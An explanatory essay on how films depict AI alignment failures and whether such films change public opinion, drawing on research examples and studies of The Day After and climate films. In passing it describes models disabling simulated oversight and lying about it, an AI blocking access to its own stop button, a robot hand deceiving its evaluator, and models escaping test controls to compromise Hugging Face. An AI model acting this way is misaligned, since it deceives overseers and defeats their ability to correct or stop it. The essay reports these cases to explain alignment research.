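# Films that show AI alignment failures to a general audience: aims, formats, examples and accuracy

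## What is an alignment failure, and what makes it hard to show on screen?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An alignment failure, or misalignment, occurs when a capable system pursues something else. Worries about this go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Since the late 2010s, filmmakers, campaign groups and some researchers have tried to explain them to a general audience through feature films, short fiction, documentaries and online animation. Misalignment is harder to show on screen than a visible disaster such as a flood, because a misaligned system can appear to work properly for most of the time it is in use.

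The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This definition leaves open whose intentions count, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A film can avoid this question by giving the system one owner with one wish, and the standard laboratory examples do much the same.

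### Misuse, malfunction and the machine that hates people

Asking who, if anyone, has bad intent helps distinguish alignment failures from other AI harms. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe risks partly on that basis. If a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, that is misuse, because a person wants the harm and the system does as asked. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake. In the paper's less dramatic example of misalignment, a system gives confident answers that pass human checks, although it "knows" they are wrong.

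The paper's diagram sums up misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", a phrase that would suit a film poster. In the footnotes, "knowing" also covers a bias that training instilled, and even a case in which training led the system to treat a harmful action as a good one, so an AI doesn't have to become conscious to be misaligned.

The word "malfunction" is ambiguous here. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which includes misalignment. In ordinary speech, a malfunctioning machine is one that jams or behaves erratically. This everyday sense is close to what Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call a failure of capability in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which an agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. They distinguish this from a failure of goal, in which the agent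 competently pursues the wrong goal. They argue that the competent failure may be more dangerous because a skilled agent can get much further in the wrong direction.

In the usual film version, from HAL to Skynet, the machine becomes conscious and then fears or resents its makers. Researchers' definitions require neither consciousness nor such a motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deception, planning and the evasion of oversight purely by a system's outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness. Great harm does not require hostility either. In a statement on a US Senate website, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, pointed out that humans have caused a mass extinction of other species over 10,000 years without bearing them ill will, simply because human goals conflicted with those species'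 interests.

Still, the convention has some basis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". No one intended that output, so it counts as misalignment, though it is unclear whether such episodes are early signs of anything worse. A screenwriter could give the line to a film villain unchanged, but the audience would learn almost nothing about why the chatbot produced it.

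### What a camera would catch

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. The standard AI example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). The team trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. They assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the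 wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

The boat clip works very well on screen as long as the score is visible. Viewers can then see that the boat is doing extremely well at something, and may begin to suspect the scoring rule. Without the score, they would just see a broken boat. But the clip doesn't show that someone had earlier decided to trust that rule.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. This can happen even when the scoring rule is faultless. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns its reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and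 ran to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the failure became much rarer, which is good evidence that it depended on which situations the training included.

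The failure is hard to film because training footage of this agent could look exactly like footage of an agent that had learned to seek coins, even in close-up. An editor can reveal the failure by cutting from training to the test, where the agent runs past the coin, but viewers still have to guess what its goal is. The researchers also had to infer the goal from behaviour. They concluded that it was probably "move right", and their further experiments favoured this over the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall.

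An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which keys open chests and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense, and then reversed the ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and collecting them took time. It had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves. A film of this would show hoarding, and viewers would call it greed, but the shortage of keys that explains it occurred during training, before the scene begins. The researchers also mention the more serious possibility that a very advanced system might prevent its operators from shutting it down. A system with almost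 any goal would have a reason to do this, since it can't achieve anything while it is off.

Deceptive behaviour gives a system's overseers false beliefs about what it is doing or aiming at. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example in which a simulated robot hand, trained from human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping. A second camera at the side would show that the hand wasn't holding the object, so a director can stage the episode in two shots. Neither shot would show an intention to deceive, and there need not have been one. The evaluator approved of what looked like grasping, so training produced more of it.

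Language models deceive in words, so there is less to show on screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a game-playing AI that excused its silence to another player by claiming to be "on the phone with [its] girlfriend", which would work well in a comedy. It also describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The second finding is arguably more worrying, but it is hard to film because an accurate version would mostly show people reading.

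Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop important AI systems. In the severe scenarios of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Those scenarios remain hypothetical. In the closest cases, which come from laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts find it plausible that loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI will never develop the capabilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

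An actor could read aloud the log file that records the disabled monitor, but the pace of a failure is harder to show. A sudden takeover is easy to shoot, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, judges that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. It can also happen passively, when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without anything resisting them. A film might show this through an office where fewer people overrule the recommendation on the screen each year, even though each day looks fine.

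### A factory, an inspection and a red button

Two inspectors drive out at night to an automated ball-bearing factory to check the red button in the control room that stops the production line. The control room door will not open. They go round by the loading bay and find pallets three deep across the inner entrance, with more arriving as they watch. A driverless forklift rolls into the corridor and parks sideways. One inspector climbs over it, reaches through a service hatch and hits the button, and every machine in the building stops at once.

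Edited that way, the story is about a rebellion in which the factory works out why the visitors came and fights for its life, and the heroine kills it.

An extra minute at the start of the film could show an engineer setting up the control system with two instructions: maximise output, and stop if anyone presses the button. A colleague asks whether that's everything. It is late, and the engineer says yes. Every later shot stays the same, but the audience can now follow the calculation that led the system to use the pallets.

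Suppose the plant makes 10,000 bearings a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month, and the system estimates a 2 percent chance that an inspector will shut the line down for the whole month. If the system leaves the door clear, expected output is 0.98 × 300,000, or 294,000 bearings. If it blocks the door, it ties up a forklift and loses perhaps 40 bearings, so output is 299,960 if the blockade works. That is nearly 6,000 more bearings, and blocking the door would still increase expected output at any chance of a shutdown above 1 in 7,500. The calculation doesn't include fear of death, and it includes the inspectors only through the probability of a shutdown.

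The two versions differ most in the ending, when someone presses the stop button and the system suddenly goes silent. In the rebellion version, the silence means the system has died. In the other version, the system is following its instruction to stop when the button is pressed, and it stops instantly, as it would have on any other day. A rebelling system would have ignored the button, whereas this one obeyed it but had no reason to leave it within people's reach.

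Quick fixes tend to move the problem. If the system is told to keep the door clear, it can still interfere at the factory gate or with the inspectors' appointment. If it earns points for being stopped, it has a reason to get itself stopped. Nate Soares discussed two similar problems in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. The first involved a system given the task of filling a cauldron, and the second arose when a suspend button was added. He put both under the heading "Simple bright ideas going wrong".

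The scene simplifies the cause by putting it into words that an engineer typed, so some viewers will reasonably conclude that the factory needed a more careful engineer. It portrays specification gaming fairly but gives a poor picture of how a trained system acquires its goals. A more faithful version would show thousands of simulated shifts. In some of them, clutter happens to block the button, the line runs longer, the score comes out higher, and training strengthens whatever led to the clutter. The engineer could then search the software and find no instruction about pallets. Today's general-purpose models consist of billions or trillions of numbers that training has adjusted, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The engineer's search might be the best scene in the film, but somebody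 would have to explain to the audience why she finds nothing.

### A case outside the laboratory

Until the summer of 2026, a film on this subject had to rely mostly on toy games, laboratory tests and invented scenarios. That July, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and counts them as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

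The models did not act out of malice. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to a test. OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees the event, but Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical review at Hugging Face, the injured party, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

A film that used the incident would need to tell its audience that people had set the models a hacking test and reduced their safeguards for it, so the models did not act unprompted. People also stopped the incident, so it falls well short of severe loss of control. But it did happen to a real company, so a scriptwriter could start from a real event instead of a hypothetical one. OpenAI says attempts to cheat on the tests were a main cause and classifies them as reward hacking, the current term for much of what this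 field used to call specification gaming. OpenAI illustrated the term with an animation of a boat that collects the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing its race.

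## What do the makers want from film, and have earlier films achieved it?

People who make or fund films about AI risk have at least six aims. They may want the public to know that the problem exists, to understand how it comes about, to think the danger is more likely or more serious, to support a particular policy, or to do something about it themselves. Sometimes they hope to reach a president. A film can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. Most of the evidence on how often films succeed comes from films about nuclear war and climate change.

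### One factory, six films

In the ball-bearing factory story, a control system blocks the way to its own stop button because stopping would reduce output. The story could serve any of the six aims, but each aim would need a different script.

If the aim is awareness, many people have to hear about the film, including people who never watch it, so the money should go on stars and publicity. The reason the pallets are in the way hardly matters for this aim, and the version with the rebellious factory might well do better than the accurate one.

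A film meant to explain the mechanism needs to include the engineer and her two instructions. Preferably, it also includes the scene where she searches the software and finds nothing about pallets. The film succeeds if a viewer can explain the next day why the system blocked the door.

Risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be, is separate from understanding. A viewer who misunderstands the factory can still be terrified of it, and one who follows every step may conclude that a month's supply of ball bearings is not worth worrying about. To frighten the second viewer, the writer would have to raise the stakes and make the plant look like one in the viewer's own town.

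A film meant to build support for a policy has to include a specific policy in its story. For example, one character could propose that outside inspectors must always be able to stop an automated plant, and another should have a decent reason to object. If the film is aimed at one person in power, a private screening is enough, but the plot has to be realistic enough that an expert would say yes when that person asks whether it could really happen.

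Action is probably the hardest of the six, because viewers must believe both that the danger is real and that they can do something about it. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes a study of American high-school seniors that distinguished "concern", or frequent worry about nuclear war, from "despair", the belief that annihilation was likely and doubt that humanity would come through. The two were uncorrelated. Students with more concern tended to be more interested in government and more willing to take part in politics, while those with more despair tended to be less so. Surveys like this can't show whether the attitudes or the political interest came first, but the results give screenwriters who want viewers to join a campaign a reason to be wary of endings in which everyone dies.

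Campaigners also disagree about the use of fear. Noah Wilson, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants a mass movement strong enough to make governments slow AI development, but says the goal is not to spread panic. The essay arguing for a blockbuster, discussed below, treats fear as what motivates people.

### Why a story may persuade where an argument does not

The usual reason for choosing a story over a lecture is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed the idea in a 2000 paper, *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describing it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the story's events. In one set of experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who reported more absorption agreed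 more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and marked fewer passages as ringing false. Whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

The proposed explanation is that arguing back takes attention and a motive. An absorbed reader has little attention to spare and little motive, because looking for flaws would spoil the story. Often the story also states no claim to dispute. A person who hears a lecturer say that an advanced AI system may resist being switched off can immediately ask why a machine would care, but during the factory scene the same person is wondering whether the inspector will get over the forklift.

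Emily Moyer-Gusé, a communication researcher, extended this in *Toward a Theory of Entertainment Persuasion* (2008), which separates several kinds of resistance to persuasion. One is counter-arguing, and another is reactance, the irritation people feel when someone tries to tell them what to think. A plot reduces reactance by hiding the attempt. A third is the belief that bad things happen to other people, which may weaken when viewers identify with a character who suffers them. A sympathetic human character is therefore probably more important to a film about misalignment than a convincing robot.

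However, readers absorbed in Green and Brock's murder story came away with a harsher view of psychiatric patients in general, based on one fictional killer. The theory doesn't predict that a story will persuade people more when its implied claim is true. Green and Brock's evidence also came from written stories, and a film that stops to explain a scoring rule may lose the absorption it relies on.

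### The argument for an AGI blockbuster

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes acting on these hopes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The essay concludes that a well-made feature film in which AGI slowly brings about humanity's destruction "may be the only way for public opinion to change". Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

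It starts from the claim that the public knows existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably permanent) only as a Terminator story, dismisses it as silly, and worries instead about deepfakes, personal data, biased algorithms and jobs. Polls support part of this. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which Wilson cites, 67 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when asked to name important problems, people put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. All of these polls predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but they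 suggest that many people had already heard the warning and gave it little priority.

The next premise is that articles and expert explanations will not fix this. The author's evidence is that nobody adopted the six-month pause campaigners had asked for, and that more companies were pursuing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans across a very wide range of mental tasks. This shows that companies and governments were not persuaded, but not that the articles failed with their readers. In Wilson's small pilot, which had no control group, most participants said that a few minutes' reading had made them more concerned.

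The author expects any large shift in opinion to follow from scares, since most people want to grow old and want their grandchildren to do the same. Trippenbach and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that reminders of death make people defensive. In their own test of AI messages, extinction did worst of all the themes.

The author thinks a film could succeed where headlines fail because it can make exponential growth feel real. It would open in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents and flawed chatbots, build up very slowly, and end the world in the last few minutes. It would include thinly disguised versions of real companies but not Terminator or HAL. The suggested causes of death are less well chosen. One is "malicious actors" who send drone swarms to destroy crops. That is misuse, so a director could follow that part of the brief without ever showing an alignment failure. One commenter proposed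 a better villain, an AI that is only trying to do what it has been told.

In the author's scenario, alarmed viewers then protest, legislators respond by limiting computing power and requiring AI systems to be tested before release, and China comes to the negotiating table because it is convinced that American fear is real. Viewers would also leave the cinema understanding alignment, so a single film would achieve all six aims. The author is tentative about this, writing at one point, "Or perhaps not." Another commenter noted that at least two films about misalignment were already in production, so Hollywood might pay for such films without donors' help.

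The essay cites four earlier films as precedents: *The Day After*, *The Day After Tomorrow*, *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of armed microdrones. Researchers surveyed audiences of the first three.

### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, reports that it drew 62 percent of people watching television at that hour and calls it the most-watched television film in history.

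Its makers had different aims. In public they called it an apolitical "public service announcement". According to Intondi (2024), in *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, Brandon Stoddard, the executive who conceived it, did not want to leave viewers "catatonic". He wanted them to decide for themselves what to do about the danger. The director, Nicholas Meyer, hoped the film would help unseat President Reagan, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states a year later.

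Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. The film had not transformed views on armaments and nuclear war, and calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC and campaign groups showed no new antinuclear crusade. The one surprise was a shift in Reagan's favour, of the kind leaders often get in a crisis. Overpeck mentions a poll reported in *Time* that similarly found more support for Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer people who thought war likely.

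Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found a good deal of change when they surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. People now thought more about nuclear war, and more of them intended to act against it, especially if they had watched. But they also felt less able to make a difference, thought survival less likely and had less wish to survive.

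The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Crossen and colleagues looked for changed opinions about weapons and found almost none. Schofield and Pavelchak looked at how much people thought about the subject, how they felt and what they meant to do, and they say that polls about government policy had missed most of the effect. But people may not act on their intentions, and many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched, which they attribute partly to the controversy around the film. Their survey therefore can't separate the effect of the film from that of the weeks of magazine covers and arguments, or of anything else that happened between the two interviews.

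Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film and its reception more than the film changed the debate. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed nuclear weapons, put its members on more than 150 television programmes and more than 100 radio programmes on the day before and the day after the broadcast. Activists circulated advance copies, ran viewing parties and wrote a manual for speakers, while conservatives attacked a film that many of them had not yet seen. A television news programme followed two families who watched it. The Levys, who already favoured nuclear deterrence, considered it propaganda, and the Bartons, who already wanted an end to the arms build-up, hoped it would shock complacent people.

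The panic commentators had feared didn't happen either, and hotlines for distraught viewers stayed mostly quiet. Some people were badly upset, and one student who had been an extra in the film planned to watch it with her teddy bear.

### Did it change Reagan's mind?

The film's reputation rests more on President Reagan's reaction than on those surveys. ABC had sent the White House a copy, and Reagan watched it at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for October 10, Reagan (1983) wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He was much less hawkish in public from early 1984, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles.

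In JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?*, Meyer says that the film sent Reagan "into such a tailspin" that he signed the treaty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has called the film a turning point for foreign policy. In 2010, Meyer dismissed as a myth the story that Reagan sent him a telegram saying the film had played a part, but Webb (2019), in an article also called *The Day After*, repeats it as fact.

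Three sentences after the famous line in his diary, Reagan concluded from the film that the country must do everything possible to keep a deterrent and make sure that a nuclear war never happened. Deterrence was already his policy. On November 18, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote "we're going to take it over", meaning that his administration would present it as a reason to carry on as before. His secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said that avoiding nuclear war had been the basis of American policy for decades. Nobody has shown that the interview caused Reagan's gain in the polls.

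David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, makes a more careful case than Meyer. His article *The Day After* (2023) places the film among several shocks in the autumn of 1983. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, a bombing had killed many US Marines in Beirut, and Soviet commanders had misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for an attack. Craig says that Reagan was already a nuclear abolitionist in private. This makes it more believable that the film affected Reagan, but harder to say how much of the change was due to it.

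The diary has the same problem. In the entry for November 18, which could suggest a softer line, Reagan also describes a briefing on the plan for a nuclear attack as "a most sobering experience" and discusses how to set up channels to the Soviets, whom he thought "paranoid about being attacked". But the military chiefs had worked on that plan for two years, after a request Reagan made in October 1981, long before he saw the film. American missiles went to Europe after the broadcast as planned, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy. The treaty came four years later, under a new Soviet leader. The evidence supports little more than the claim that the film may have strengthened a fear Reagan already had.

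### Two films about the climate

In the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a sudden ice age. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed Americans a week before the film's release and again about four weeks later, adding extra people who had seen it to the second survey. He reports on The State of SIE, a website about entertainment with a social purpose, that 83 percent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not.

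However, these people chose for themselves whether to watch the film. Suppose it changed no minds, but people who were already worried were about 1.9 times as likely to buy a ticket as everyone else. If 72 of every 100 adults were worried and 28 were not, the ratio of worried to unworried viewers would be 1.9 × 72 to 28, or about 137 to 28, so 83 percent of the audience would be worried. Differences in who bought tickets could therefore explain the entire gap. Leiserowitz used statistical controls, which make this less likely, but controls can only adjust for differences that a survey has measured. A Big Think column pointed out the same problem with *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *The Passion of the Christ*, whose audiences mostly agreed with them already.

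The blockbuster essay also credits *The Day After Tomorrow* with changing "voting patterns". A survey from the early summer of 2004 could record only how people intended to vote in November, not how they voted.

British researchers avoided part of the selection problem by surveying people at the cinema. For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe and colleagues (2006) had 300 filmgoers in Norwich complete one part of a questionnaire before the film and the other after it. Everyone had chosen to see the film, so a difference between the two parts can't be due to who bought a ticket. Viewers were significantly more concerned about climate change afterwards, at least in the short term. Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge also questioned filmgoers, some on the way in and others on the way out, and published the result as a letter in *Science*. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004)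 reports that they asked people how they would like to spend $1,000. Those who had seen the film wanted to put more of it into reducing greenhouse gases, but they were less likely to understand the science correctly.

Balmford's result is probably the most awkward precedent for a film about misalignment. Viewers could leave an AI thriller more willing to pay for safety research but also more certain that the danger is a machine that hates them. Whether this counts as a success depends on which of the six aims the makers had. *Cinematic Arguments (2006)* records that Greenpeace, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution were among the campaign groups and scientific institutes that set up websites to explain the real science behind *The Day After Tomorrow*, evidently because they saw that the film's account needed correcting.

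In a paper on a later climate film, Howell compares five studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* from four countries. The American and British researchers found more concern among viewers, and the others did not investigate it. Motivation to act rose in the American study, the Japanese study and one of the two British studies, but did not change in the remaining two.

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), a documentary based on Al Gore's slide lecture on global warming, seems a better model for anyone who wants viewers to understand something. Jessica Nolan tested it in two studies, published in 2010 as *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*. After the film, viewers knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions. A follow-up in the second study found that, a month later, this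 extra willingness had not necessarily led to action. The blockbuster essay mentions that the effect fades, and its author takes this as a reason to keep the subject in the news.

Another Big Think column, written about two years after the film's premiere, cited several polls in which American views on climate change had hardly changed. People who were already concerned had come to feel more strongly about it, while many others continued to ignore the problem. This is consistent with Nolan, since a documentary can teach the people who watch it without affecting the views of those who don't.

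### When a president watches a film

Audience surveys are irrelevant to makers who hope to reach one powerful person. Two stories besides *The Day After* come up here, and both involve a computer that gets out of control.

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager dials into a military computer by accident and starts what he thinks is a game of global thermonuclear war. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan saw the film at Camp David and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy on the security of government telecommunications and computer systems.

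The causal case is stronger here than for the treaty, because the president asked a specific question, an official had to answer it, and a directive on the same subject followed fifteen months later. But the work was already under way. The Pentagon had set up a computer security centre in 1981, and the new directive replaced one on telecommunications security from the Carter years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about intrusions into networked computers since 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him about their plot. The film probably affected when the government acted and how much attention the problem received, but the expertise already existed.

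Oddly, officials in Washington responded to only one of the two dangers in *WarGames*. The film's computer keeps trying to win its simulated war and very nearly launches real missiles, which is a fair picture of a system competently pursuing the wrong goal. But the directive was about protecting systems from intruders like the film's teenager. It didn't address the computer's goal, presumably because officials had people working on break-ins and nobody responsible for the other problem.

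The second story is from October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, had watched it with him and said that if Biden had not been concerned about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

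Reed's remark is weak evidence that the film led to the executive order. The film opened in American cinemas on July 12. On July 21 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said that it was already developing an executive order. Nine days is probably too short a time for the film to have prompted the order, and Reed did not claim that it had. The film may have made Biden keener to sign it, but nobody can measure that effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

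### What AI lacks, and what it shares

Viewers of *The Day After* already knew what a nuclear weapon does. They had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is why the film could work when warnings about extinction from AI mostly don't. Their explanation is plausible, but it deserves some caution because they offer it to account for an apparent exception to their own theory. AI now has a real event to show, the Hugging Face incident, but it left no ruins to photograph. Somebody would have to explain what a sandbox was and why the models tried to get out of it before the incident could frighten an audience.

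The antinuclear movement also had a simple demand, a freeze on the arms race. A huge crowd had marched for it in New York in June 1982, and support was as high as 8 in 10 in polls that year. This may be one reason the film changed so few opinions on policy, since most people who could be persuaded already had been. Fear had been high too. In Powell's survey data, expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982, a year before the broadcast. The AI essay's demands are limits on computing power, reporting rules, testing before release and an international agreement. Each may be sensible, but a viewer leaving the cinema would struggle to say what the filmmakers wanted.

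Even a clear demand can leave viewers with little to do. A few weeks before *The Day After*, the astronomer Carl Sagan described in a Sunday magazine how smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the Earth. Powell notes that a box headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO" invited readers to write one letter to Reagan and another to the Soviet leader. It would be just as embarrassing for a film about AI to warn of the end of civilisation and then ask viewers only to write letters.

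In one respect, AI in 2025 was quite a promising subject for a filmmaker. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public broadly supports strong regulation but gives the subject low priority, and *The Day After* seems to have been best at getting people to think about its subject. Schofield and Pavelchak's results suggest that the argument around a film can do this even for people who never see it. That is a reason to spend money on debates, interviews and people who can answer questions on the night, and perhaps less on depicting the disaster.

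Opponents can use the same night to promote their own position, though. Reagan's staff needed only one interview to present an antinuclear film as support for their nuclear policy. An AI company could do something similar after a film about misalignment, by agreeing that the danger is terrible and arguing that a careful company therefore has to build the technology first.

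## What have cinema features shown audiences about AI going wrong?

Stories about dangerous machines are far older than research on alignment. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal trace thinking machines back to the *Iliad*, in which Hephaestus has golden handmaidens that can speak and reason. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they examined about 300 works and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that machines will let them live longer, but fear becoming less human. They hope for freedom from work, but fear that nobody will need them. They want machines to satisfy every desire, but fear that people will then lose interest in one another. They want power over their enemies, but fear that the machines providing it will turn on their owners.

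This scheme sorts stories by what people wanted from the machine, so it gives little information about how the machine goes wrong. *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator* all belong under power and uprising because they are about American military computers, but the computers go wrong for different reasons, and the one in *WarGames* isn't rebelling.

### Six machines and what is wrong with them

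In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. The film never quite explains why, but HAL's designer does in the sequel, *2010* (1984). HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distorting or concealing it, which conflicted with an order from officials to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts. With the crew dead, HAL would have nobody to deceive and could finish the mission alone.

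*2010*, the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is right that two instructions can produce a disaster together even if each seemed reasonable to whoever gave it. HAL has no claws or guns. Boyd points out in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* that it is frightening because it controls the ship, the air and the information. The sequel's diagnosis is misleading, though. HAL's designer says that it became paranoid, as if he were its psychiatrist, and he finds the cause quickly and completely, which the engineers of a modern model often can't do. The explanation also came sixteen years after the first film, and far more people remember HAL's red eye than the reason it failed.

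The plot of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) explains why its AI goes wrong. An American scientist builds a computer to prevent war and gives it control of the nuclear missiles. It discovers a Soviet counterpart, links up with it, and threatens to destroy cities unless people obey. By its own standard it succeeds, since there will be no more wars. The film gets this literal pursuit of a mission about right. Its treatment of the off switch deserves more attention. The designers deliberately made Colossus impossible to switch off because an enemy might have tried to, which meant they couldn't switch it off either. But Colossus takes over within days and then tells the world, so someone who learned about loss of control from this film would expect to notice it happening.

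In *WarGames* (1983), the film that worried President Reagan about computer security, the military hands missile launches to a computer because too many human crews fail to turn their keys in a drill. When the teenager who has started the war game asks the computer whether this is a game or real, it asks what the difference is. The line works very well because nothing in the computer's objective separates a simulated missile from a real one, so the difference exists only for the people. The ending is less convincing. The computer plays noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win, then applies the lesson to nuclear war and gives up, exactly as its makers would have wished. The CoinRun agent carried over the wrong lesson just from one level of a platform game to another.

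Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), appears mainly through what other characters say about it. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and it started a nuclear war to stop them. Researchers would predict that a system with almost any goal would resist shutdown. But Skynet doesn't seem to have a goal of the kind that the factory's control system has when it blocks a door for the sake of ball bearings. Skynet wants to survive, and after that it wants people dead, so viewers learn to watch for a machine that becomes self-aware and starts to hate them.

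Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), deceives people in order to escape. Her maker, the head of a search company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava causes power cuts that turn off the cameras, uses them to warn Caleb about his host, and encourages him to fall for her. He helps her get out, and she leaves him locked in the building. Her maker had secretly designed the visit to test whether she could use Caleb to escape. So the test rewarded deception, much as human approval rewarded the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The power cuts are also well chosen, because an evaluation is of little use if the system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

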